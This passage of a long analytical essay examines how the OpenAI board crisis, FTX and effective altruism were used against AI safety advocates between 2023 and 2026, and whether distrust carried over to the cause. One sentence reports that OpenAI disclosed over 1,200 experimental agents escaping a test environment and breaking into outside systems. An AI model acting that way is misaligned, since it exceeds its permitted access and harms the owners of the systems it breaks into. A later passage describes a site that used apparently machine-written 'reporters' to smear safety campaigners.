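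Toner gave her first detailed public account on a podcast in late May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it outright. By her account, the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, and he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She also said that after her paper appeared, he lied to other directors to try to remove her. Fortune (2024) wrote that the lack of clear reasons in November had made the directors look like "a bunch of clumsy amateurs", and that people now knew much more.

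Some of Toner's examples were open to dispute. OpenAI had considered ChatGPT a minor research preview, and a version of the underlying model had been available to software developers for months, so its managers might honestly have thought the board did not need to know. Toner said that Altman could always offer an innocent explanation for a single incident, but that the directors had stopped believing him because the incidents accumulated. That kind of distrust is difficult to convey in a press release. But the board could have described the ChatGPT and Startup Fund examples in two sentences, and the public heard them six months later, too late to affect the outcome.

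Her account also shows why the safety explanation was partly right. The directors thought Altman had misrepresented, among other things, how OpenAI checked its models for danger, and a board responsible for safe AI could hardly ignore that. But they did not dismiss him to slow the company down.

### Testimony under oath

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later started a competing company, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. His lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, so they questioned the people who had tried to remove him, although the suit did not depend on whether the board had been right to dismiss him.

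In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo and had believed Altman should go. He said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. The memo repeated Murati's claim, which she had heard from Lightcap, that Altman had lost an earlier job for similar behaviour. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and he didn't speak to several other people he named in the memo. He said that it "didn't occur" to him and that he had fully believed Murati. He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, but when a lawyer asked whether he had discovered facts that changed his view, he said no.

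Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had reasons to go easy on Altman. His confirmation of the memo is therefore more persuasive than his criticism of the board, although WilmerHale had reached much the same conclusion about how the directors acted.

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026, and the jury heard from most of the people involved. In recorded testimony, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, and said that no single incident had led to his dismissal. McCauley said the directors had "real doubs that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Another former director, Shivon Zilis, supported Toner's complaint about ChatGPT, recalling that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that it was released without any communication. Zilis was not a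 neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

Murati's testimony probably helped the directors' case most, because she was the original source for much of the memo and yet had helped to restore Altman. She said he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she also described Altman telling her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". This appears to be an incident from the memo that Sutskever admitted he had known about only second-hand, whereas the jury heard about it directly from Murati.

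Altman denied the accusations. Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026) reported that he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he also criticised how the board had removed him and said there had been misunderstandings but that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

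On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, the jury found that Musk had filed his suit too late, so it never had to decide whom to believe. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims (Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). Musk said he would appeal. Altman kept his job, though he had "hardly emerged unscathed" after so many witnesses had called him dishonest, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

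### What the directors recovered

No known poll tracked public opinion of Toner or McCauley, so any judgement about their reputations has to rest on what former colleagues, lawyers and journalists said. These people increasingly accepted that the directors had been sincere. In November 2023 one could think the directors had invented a complaint about candour to hide a plan to slow AI down. By May 2026 a law firm hired by their successors had found their statement accurate, and two of OpenAI's most senior former executives had supported its substance under oath.

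Psychologists who study trust distinguish integrity violations, which show bad faith, from competence violations, which show a lack of skill. Later evidence largely cleared the directors of bad faith but gave people more reason to think they had handled the dismissal badly. Before 2025 the public did not know that the directors had relied so heavily on screenshots from one executive, Murati, or that they apparently had no plan to secure her support. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and did not realise that she was the wind (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026, in Chinese). That is a sharp criticism of Murati, but the directors had chosen her as interim chief executive and might have asked her beforehand what she would do.

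Murati has not changed her mind about the outcome. In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. She seems to believe both that the directors' complaints had substance and that someone had to reverse their decision. Others may well agree, which would explain how the directors could regain respect without anyone proposing to reinstate them.

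The directors' board seats mattered more than their reputations, because they could influence OpenAI only while they sat on its board. In 2024 the company closed two teams that had worked on the long-term risks of AI. Campbell, who left when she lost her place on one of them, told the jury that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Nobody knows whether Toner and McCauley could have saved the teams if they had not lost their seats in November 2023.

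The board's legal power survived OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still replace the company's directors at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But those directors know that in 2023 the staff and Microsoft defeated a board that was acting within its rights. The foundation's board includes Altman and D'Angelo, who once voted to dismiss him. It also includes Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, so a background in AI safety does not disqualify someone from serving on it.

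## Who used the episodes against AI safety, and how?

Opponents of AI regulation were citing FTX and the airstrike proposal months before the OpenAI board crisis, which became their third example. Investors, lobbyists and government officials have used these episodes ever since, as have scholars and safety researchers with no business interests to protect, and nearly all of them started from something true.

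### Marc Andreessen's essays

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in many AI companies, including OpenAI. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, he compared campaigners for AI regulation to the supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists wanted the ban because they thought drinking was sinful, and bootleggers wanted it because they could sell illegal liquor. He argued that some people likewise sincerely feared AI, while some company bosses hoped regulation would keep out competitors. He suspected that anyone who was paid a salary or given grants to spread alarm was a bootlegger too.

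He then called concern about AI risk a cult whose rich donors had included Bankman-Fried "until recently". He said some believers would go as far as bombing data centres and risking nuclear war, and concluded that people with such extreme beliefs should not decide the law.

Andreessen's facts were mostly right. Bankman-Fried had given the field large sums, Yudkowsky had proposed airstrikes, and many safety researchers live on grants. But Yudkowsky was writing for himself, and he had rejected the milder six-month pause that many others supported. Andreessen's point about salaries also applies to him, because his firm makes more money if AI companies grow without restrictions.

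Later critics have mostly argued as Andreessen did. They treat something that one person did or wrote as typical of a group, then use the group's character to dismiss its members' predictions about AI. Each step needs its own support. A donor's fraud reveals little about the people he funded unless they knew of it, ignored warnings or held principles that encouraged it. Even if the group were a cult, its predictions about AI could still be correct.

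Andreessen also attacked the prediction itself. He argued that AI is code that people write and run, that it has no wish to kill anyone, and that believers in the danger had offered no testable hypothesis. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether Bankman-Fried was honest.

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. He wrote that slowing AI would cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented were a form of murder. The manifesto pleased the accelerationists, a loose online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. The name of their philosophy, "effective accelerationism", is a parody of effective altruism.

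### Who paid the advisers in Washington

The same month, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government. In December he reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI, had received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

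Critics quoted in this coverage feared that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from the harm AI was already doing to distant catastrophes. They also thought strict licensing, which some safety advocates favoured, would benefit established companies. FTX was mostly background, though Bankman-Fried's trial was under way when the first article appeared.

Bordelon had no evident stake in the outcome, and the public has good reason to ask who pays the people advising on a law. Open Philanthropy was far from neutral, since it had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and had close personal ties to Anthropic. But an outside salary does not prove that a fellow followed the donor's wishes, and Horizon denied directing the fellows' work.

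Politico then found that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through a separate scientific fellowship. Outside money was therefore a general problem, and arguably a worse one when it came from companies that Congress might regulate. But opponents of AI safety found the first story more useful, because they could use it to describe almost any bill as the work of one billionaire's network.

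### The campaign against SB 1047

These critics attacked California's SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Under the final version, developers of models that cost over $100 million to train would have had to write and follow safety plans, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth-led advocacy group Encode.

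Opponents portrayed the bill as the work of effective altruists who believed in science fiction. The Center for AI Safety was easy to attack because it had taken Bankman-Fried's money. In July 2024 Solana's Pirate Wires reported that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that sold safety testing for AI models. The bill would have required outside audits, so he might have profited from a law that his organisation sponsored. Hendrycks announced that he would give up his shares and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to do the same.

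Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest, whatever he intended, and Pirate Wires was right to report it. But his opponents had larger conflicts. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in start-ups that the law might one day cover. Meta released its models for anyone to modify and worried about being liable for what other people did with them.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which counts against Andreessen's theory about bootleggers. If the leading companies wanted regulation to protect themselves from competition, they should have welcomed the bill. Only Anthropic came to support it, cautiously, after Wiener accepted several of its amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. His veto message did not mention effective altruism.

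### Leading the Future and the impostor account

In August 2025 opponents of AI regulation set up Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Its main funders were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving $50.1 million in its first four and a half months. One early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored an AI safety bill, but Piper (2026) reported in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that he gained support after the attacks.

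The super PAC's allies made the most use of a later event, the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Several people connected with the group blamed the attack on the inflammatory language of AI's critics. They had some basis, since the accused man had written about extinction and posted on PauseAI's chat server. But blaming the critics also served their interests, because a legislator who thinks safety campaigners are dangerous will be reluctant to meet them.

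Some of the accusations came from Acutus, an anonymous news site with reporters who do not seem to exist. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI company watchdog the Midas Project, investigated the site in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026). Acutus had published 94 articles in under four months. An AI detector classified 69% of them as fully machine-written and another 28% as partly so. The site's code included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", and Michael Chen, a "reporter" who emailed people for interviews, appeared to be software.

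In one article, Acutus attacked the broadcaster John Sherman, who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the danger of AI. The site listed the clients of his unrelated video business and said it had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. It also named an adviser to his non-profit and wrote that she "did not denounce the calls for violence". The article thus held his adviser responsible for his remark and put pressure on his clients. PauseAI had received an email from "Michael Chen" too. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* dates the email to February, two months before the attack on Altman's home, and describes its subject as "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

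Johnston traced the site to Leading the Future through a Republican public relations firm. The firm's president had promoted Acutus articles and appeared in one as an expert. The firm listed the consultancy Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive had co-founded the super PAC. Johnston presented the connection as his best guess, and these links alone would have been weak evidence. Leading the Future then replied that it had not known about the platform, that an outside vendor seemed to have used it without permission, and that it had dismissed the vendor. Although the group denied responsibility, its reply confirmed that someone working for it had used the site.

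By June, Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had made a more serious allegation, connecting two anonymous X accounts to Build American AI, the super PAC's sister organisation. "Doomers are dumb" mocked safety campaigners, while "John Doomer" posed as one. According to their description, quoted in the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, John Doomer answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911" two weeks before the attack on Altman's home. They also described a post from the account comparing Altman to a caterpillar that murders insects.

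If this is right, someone on the industry's side was inventing the kind of extremist that others on the same side were denouncing. But opponents of the super PAC have described the evidence with varying care. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign page urging politicians to refuse the group's money, used the word "allegedly". The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* stated as fact that the super PAC had paid for the accounts. It also pointed out that almost everyone amplifying the accounts' posts was close to the group. A connection to Build American AI does not show who wrote the posts or who in the organisation approved them, and the amplification is even weaker evidence of either.

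OpenAI denied any part in this. A spokesperson told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with either group and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". Brockman had donated $25 million, but OpenAI called that a personal matter. Obsolete questioned the denial because OpenAI's political strategist, Chris Lehane, had helped to set up the super PAC, and Build American AI's director had once called OpenAI a funder in a text to a reporter. Lovely quoted no reply from Leading the Future about the impostor account.

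### Effective altruism as an insult in government

Trump administration officials invoked effective altruism by name more than they cited particular episodes. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had claimed effective altruist money funded a campaign of fear. Donors linked to the movement do fund a lot of work on AI risk, including public advocacy. But many Americans dislike AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In June 2026, for instance, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, supported a permanent ban on data centres in their city.

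Pete Hegseth's attack in February 2026 came out of a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and fire on targets without human control. When the company refused to drop these exclusions, Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk and accused it of using the rhetoric of effective altruism to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

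Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, and many of its staff have roots in effective altruism. But a civil liberties lawyer or an army officer could want the same two limits without having heard of the movement. Hegseth avoided explaining why the military needed the uses they ruled out by attributing the limits to an unpopular philosophy, and he gave other suppliers a reason not to ask for similar terms.

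The administration criticized effective altruism again in September, when the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Forlini (2026) argues in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that opponents of regulation were trying to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The administration feared falling behind China, and it feared that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that depended heavily on AI companies.

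Effective altruism was easy to caricature. In a 2024 survey, about 70% of its members leaned left, a similar share were men, and their average age was 32. Yet Sam Altman had also warned loudly about AI the week before Forlini wrote, and nobody could plausibly call him a follower of the movement. Directors with ties to it had once fired him.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The alarm that had provoked the officials in September began with one employee. On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169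 million views by the following Sunday, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher who had left OpenAI with a similar complaint.

Anthropic's staff largely agreed with Coxon, although companies usually dispute what a departing critic says in public. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, said Coxon was right and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. Within days, dozens of members of Congress were calling for action.

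Critics soon claimed that the whole thing had been arranged. Parker Thayer, who researches the funding of political causes for a conservative think tank, called it the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, set out Thayer's evidence. Well-known believers in AI catastrophe had reposted Coxon in the first minutes, when attention counts most with X's algorithm. Many of them received money from the same two sources, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn and Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had both invested in Anthropic. The resignation also came very close in time to Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, replied to Thayer that somebody had been preparing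 the ground for this "psy op" for a long time.

Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher who is trying to build artificial general intelligence, looked into Coxon's past and, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), disputed the popular story of a programmer who suddenly became afraid of his own work. He wrote that Coxon had belonged to the movement before he joined either company and had chosen his timing with its support. Goertzel still thought Coxon's fear was sincere.

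The longest version of the case, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), appeared in a conservative student newspaper at Stanford. It starts with OpenAI's disclosure in July that more than 1,200 of its experimental agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced separate AI bills in Congress. Both men had accepted donations from Anthropic. Five days after that, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow down automated AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, had helped to organise it.

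Wang then traced the careers of Guidelight's leaders. Page Hedley had used the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, had spoken at an effective altruism conference and had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Steven Adler had worked at an institute founded by Jason Crawford, whom Wang calls a fellow effective altruist. Adler had also donated to a political committee that got most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic.

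Some of these connections are weaker than they look. Hedley worked at Longview in 2024 and 2025, long after the Future Fund had dissolved, so the only link to Bankman-Fried is that Longview had once taken his money. Crawford is best known for arguing that the world needs faster technological progress, which makes him an unlikely mentor for a conspiracy to slow it down. Obernolte is an unlikely recruit too, because the Tech Oversight Project had been campaigning against him that June for co-writing a draft bill to override state AI safety laws.

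The better evidence for a plot is true, but it would exist even without one. The field is small and has only a handful of large donors, so it is bound to be full of shared funders, former colleagues and mutual followers. Many people are already worried about AI when they join an AI company, as Coxon apparently was. Anyone who had warned of AI catastrophe for years would have reposted an insider's warning at once anyway.

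A reader might start by putting the chance that campaigners planned the resignation at 20%. If they did plan it, the chance that advocates would repost it within minutes might be 95%. If they did not, it might still be 80%. By Bayes' rule, the quick reposts should then raise the reader's estimate only to about 23%. These numbers are invented, but any evidence that is nearly as likely without a plot as with one will have a similarly small effect. Messages agreeing a date in advance would be far more informative, as would proof that Anthropic's managers had known. Thayer's evidence, as Ough sets it out, included nothing of that kind.

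Whether the alarm was "coordinated" also depends on what the word means. Coxon may well have told friends when he was going to post, and they may have been ready to help, but that would be ordinary publicity, which his critics use too. The July letter had organisers, and they said so openly. The serious charge is that AI companies staged or encouraged the alarm to obtain regulation that would protect them. Thayer and Musk offered little evidence for this beyond the fact that some donors owned shares.

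Lovely defended Coxon in Obsolete by arguing that no fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a fair answer to the claim that the audience was fake, but the launch could still have been planned and then spread by itself. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reported that Coxon left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares. The resignation therefore probably cost him a lot of money, which is better evidence that he was sincere, though he could have been sincere and still had help from a public relations team.

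Even a planned resignation would not have undermined Coxon's main claim, that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. When he wrote this, readers had to trust his account of his colleagues' beliefs, so it was reasonable to question his motives. After his colleagues Hubinger and Amodei broadly confirmed what he said, the public no longer had to rely on his word or care who had reposted it. Sceptics could reply that executives attract investors by exaggerating how powerful their products are. That objection concerns the executives' honesty rather than Coxon's, but it fits Hubinger badly, since few investors want to hear that a company has no plan.

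### Bankman-Fried returns

Almost four years after FTX failed, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, commentators again brought up FTX's former stake in the company. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, pointed out that Bankman-Fried had led Anthropic's 2022 funding round, lobbied for rules in his own industry and given generously to Democrats. An advocacy group called the Innovation Council claimed that Amodei was copying Bankman-Fried's tactics to win a regulatory monopoly.

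FTX did supply most of that money, and Bankman-Fried did want Congress to regulate cryptocurrency on terms that suited him. But Strom was wrong to call FTX's money "original" funding, because Tallinn had led an earlier round in 2021. FTX's bankruptcy estate had also agreed in 2024 to sell most of its Anthropic shares. Nobody has shown that Anthropic knew the money was stolen.

Strom's article is the clearest example of Andreessen's pattern. Strom generalized from one convicted fraudster to "just about everybody" in the AI safety community, whom he described as a "clan" with the same finances and politics. He concluded that much of the alarm about AI was manipulation. He allowed that some of it was "certainly organic", but didn't explain how to tell which. Carroll (2026), in *Effective altruism*, published in the Washington Examiner later that month, called the movement the "atheist religion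 of the global tech elite".

The comparison with cryptocurrency can also be applied to opponents of AI regulation. Before Lehane helped to create Leading the Future, he organised the crypto industry's super PAC, and Josh Vlasto, who now co-leads Leading the Future, was that PAC's spokesman. If borrowing the crypto industry's political methods discredits a cause, opponents of AI regulation have the same problem as its supporters.

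### Critics without a commercial stake

Many people who attacked effective altruism over FTX had nothing to gain from unregulated AI. One was Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harm AI does to marginalised groups. Within three weeks of the bankruptcy, she argued in WIRED that billionaires such as Bankman-Fried had used their money to direct research towards speculative dangers and away from exploited workers and biased systems.

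The philosopher Émile Torres, who once belonged to the same intellectual circles, has been among the most persistent critics. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) appeared on the same day as Strom's article and used some of the same facts. Torres feared that Anthropic's share sale would bring effective altruists billions of dollars. Torres mainly accused the movement of having "produced" Bankman-Fried. William MacAskill encouraged him to "earn to give", and had argued in print that a person might do good by working for an immoral organisation. Leaders then repeated stories about Bankman-Fried's modest life while he lived in a $35 million penthouse.

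Torres calls the movement a cult, as Andreessen had called concern about AI, but does more to connect Bankman-Fried to it. If members learn that only consequences matter, one of them may decide that fraud is justified when the proceeds go to charity, which is a reason to think the crime was more than bad luck. The movement's defenders can answer that 80,000 Hours had advised against taking seriously harmful jobs even for a good cause, and that thousands of people heard the same ideas and did not steal. Torres also writes that leaders "intentionally spread lies" about how Bankman-Fried lived. His penthouse shows that the stories were false, but some of the people who told them may not have known that.

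Some of the sharpest criticism now comes from people who want AI stopped. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued in November that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. Thayer had used similar ties to suggest that fear of AI was a product of the industry. Williams thought the fear was justified and that the ties made effective altruists unlikely to act on it. The two arguments therefore conflict over whether effective altruists' money leads to too much regulation, as Thayer's implies, or too little, as Williams's does.

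In a related essay in the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful machines. Two years earlier, opponents of SB 1047 had presented him as a typical effective altruist.

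## Did the distrust last, and did it spread from the people to the cause?

What members, donors and voters did after FTX collapsed is the best evidence of whether the distrust lasted. Critics were still citing FTX in late 2026, but that shows only that they found it useful to cite. For members, the fullest record comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences, online courses, newsletter and forum.

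### Growth from a low base

Engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes declined moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25% in 2025, exceeding the Centre's target of 7.5 to 10% (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2026). The Centre produced these figures itself and had a stake in the result. Its chief executive, Zach Robinson, wrote that growth would be one of the clearest signals to the world that the movement was worth listening to. He recalled a journalist who wanted to write in early 2025 that effective altruism wasn't dead, but who had no data to prove it.

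The Centre sorts people by how involved they are and counts how many reach each level in a year. The broadest group, people exploring the movement, grew from about 47,000 to 58,000. Anyone who viewed three pages of the movement's website or clicked one link in the newsletter counted as exploring. A smaller group, people starting to act on the movement's ideas, grew from about 3,900 to 4,900. The Centre identifies them mainly by attendance at its EA Global conferences.

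| What the Centre counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors who viewed at least three pages | 31,000 | 40,208 | +30% |
| Newsletter subscribers who clicked on a link | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| People who logged in to the forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| People at EA Summits (smaller events) | 409 | 1,095 | +168% |
| People at EA Global conferences | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |

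Much of the growth came from the Centre's own efforts. For example, it held nine summits in 2025, up from three, while average attendance fell from about 136 to 122. The forum is probably a better guide to spontaneous interest, because people can log in without anyone organising an event. The number who logged in hardly changed.

A rise of 20 to 25% also doesn't mean that the movement had regained its 2022 level. If engagement had fallen by 10% in each of the two bad years, it would have been at 81% of that level by the end of 2024, and growth of 22% would have brought it back to 99%. If it had fallen by 15% a year, the same growth would have brought it back to only 88%. Either is possible, because the Centre built its counting model at the start of 2025 and described the earlier declines only as moderate.

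The newsletter's mailing list is one measure that did pass its old peak. It had about 64,000 subscribers in January 2026, though it would have had about 70,000 if it had kept growing at the rate it did before FTX failed. But the 2022 peak is a questionable benchmark, because Bankman-Fried's money and the publicity for MacAskill's book helped produce it.

None of these figures measures trust directly. New recruits can replace people who left in disgust, and a student who started university in 2025 was probably about 15 when FTX went bankrupt. The Centre did see signs of deeper commitment. At its conferences in 2025, 151 people pledged a tenth of their income to charity and another 205 made a trial pledge. Counting each trial pledge as a tenth of a full one, the total was 76% higher than in 2024. Robinson also thought morale was much higher than in the two previous years, though he based this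 on anecdotes and on how many people wanted to work with his staff.

Donations recovered more clearly in causes unrelated to AI. The movement's Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has paid for AI safety work, was in "maintenance mode" until the Centre could hire someone to run it full-time. Its problem was a lack of staff, so this is weak evidence that donors distrusted AI safety. The AI safety field kept growing throughout, and people still wanted jobs in it, whatever FTX did to the movement that had supplied many of its recruits.

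### Attempts at repair

Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre and several other effective altruist organisations, commissioned a law firm to investigate its relationship with FTX. The lawyers found no evidence that the charity's staff or trustees had known about the fraud. In December 2023 the charity announced a settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate, under which it repaid about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It also decided to let its projects become independent organisations, so that they would no longer share a board and legal risks. The separation took longer than planned, and the Centre was still part of Effective Ventures in early 2026.

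The investigation addressed only part of the members' complaint, because leaders who knew nothing of the fraud could still have judged Bankman-Fried badly. Many members had wanted to know why their leaders had praised him and whether they had ignored warnings about his character.

The Centre also appointed a new chief executive, Robinson. During the search, its board was open to taking the organisation in a different direction. In August 2024 Robinson recommitted the Centre to promoting effective altruism's general principles rather than a single cause such as AI.

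Many members had stopped using the movement's name, and some called themselves only "EA-adjacent". In 2025 one of the Centre's staff made fun of this habit in an April Fools' post. A job candidate later told her that she had been reluctant to put effective altruism on her CV, but felt embarrassed after reading the post and applied to the Centre.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It attributed the change to its growing work with other donors, so FTX may have had little to do with it. The new name gave the foundation little protection, because critics of Jacob Coxon's resignation traced the same money under that name ten months later.

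There is little evidence that any of this restored trust. Effective Ventures had repaid the money by the end of 2023, but engagement with the Centre's programmes kept falling through 2024. Growth returned only in the year the Centre made what it called its "first concerted effort" to expand the movement since FTX. Better outreach and the passage of time can explain that growth even if the investigation and the repayment had no effect. The forum's flat numbers fit this account, since they suggest the decline had stopped by itself but growth needed active recruitment. The repayment may still have prevented something worse, such as years of litigation with the estate.

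The Centre concluded that its work on the brand had not yet produced results outside the community. It began 2025 with one full-time communications employee, hoped to have seven by December, and ended with three. It blamed the shortfall partly on the damage to the movement's image, real or imagined, which made some candidates nervous about the job. Polling in early 2025 had found that people familiar with the movement viewed it about as favourably as a year before. The Centre said that public opinion seemed to have stabilised for reasons other than its own campaign, and suggested that the time since FTX might have helped more.

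### What Americans believed about the danger

Distrust of the people could have spread to the cause if the public had concluded that those warning about AI were frauds or fanatics and that AI was therefore safe. The best test is a question the pollster YouGov has asked repeatedly since 2023 about how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race".

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
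|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the question five days after TIME published Yudkowsky's essay. There is no earlier result for comparison, so the series cannot show whether FTX or the essay changed anyone's mind. YouGov (2023) asked it again on the Monday of the OpenAI crisis, when employees were signing the letter against the board. A year later the share had fallen by seven points, according to figures reported by MarketingProfs, a larger drop than chance would usually produce with samples of this size.

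This dip is the best sign in the polls that distrust might have spread to the cause, but other explanations seem likelier. ChatGPT was new and startling in early 2023, and many people had grown used to it by late 2024. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, well above the average. They were the most likely to have followed the OpenAI affair, so if it had persuaded people that the danger was imaginary, one might expect them to be less worried than everyone else. Concern recovered to 43% by June 2025 (YouGov, 2025), even though the people who lost their standing in 2023 had not regained it.

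The question is ambiguous. Someone may be "very concerned" because she thinks extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible even though she thinks it is very unlikely. A change in the answers is still informative as long as the wording stays the same.

Pew Research Center has a longer series about a milder worry, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. The question covers lost jobs and fake videos as much as extinction, so it measures the public's general unease, which grew sharply during the year of the TIME essay and did not fade after the OpenAI crisis.

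Polls in autumn 2026 found higher levels of fear. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A Politico poll that Forlini cited found 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

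YouGov's 46% and Quinnipiac's 73% come from different questions, so the 27-point gap between them doesn't measure a rise in fear. YouGov asked whether people worried that AI "will cause" the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to worry about. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and showed that wording and answer options make a large difference to the results. Pew, for example, let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. All five surveys still found more Americans negative about AI than positive.

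Only one comparison of how many people worried about AI ending humanity in 2023 and 2026 avoids this problem, and it divides people by their politics. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Unless moderates had become much less worried, the country as a whole was more worried than it had been just after the TIME essay.

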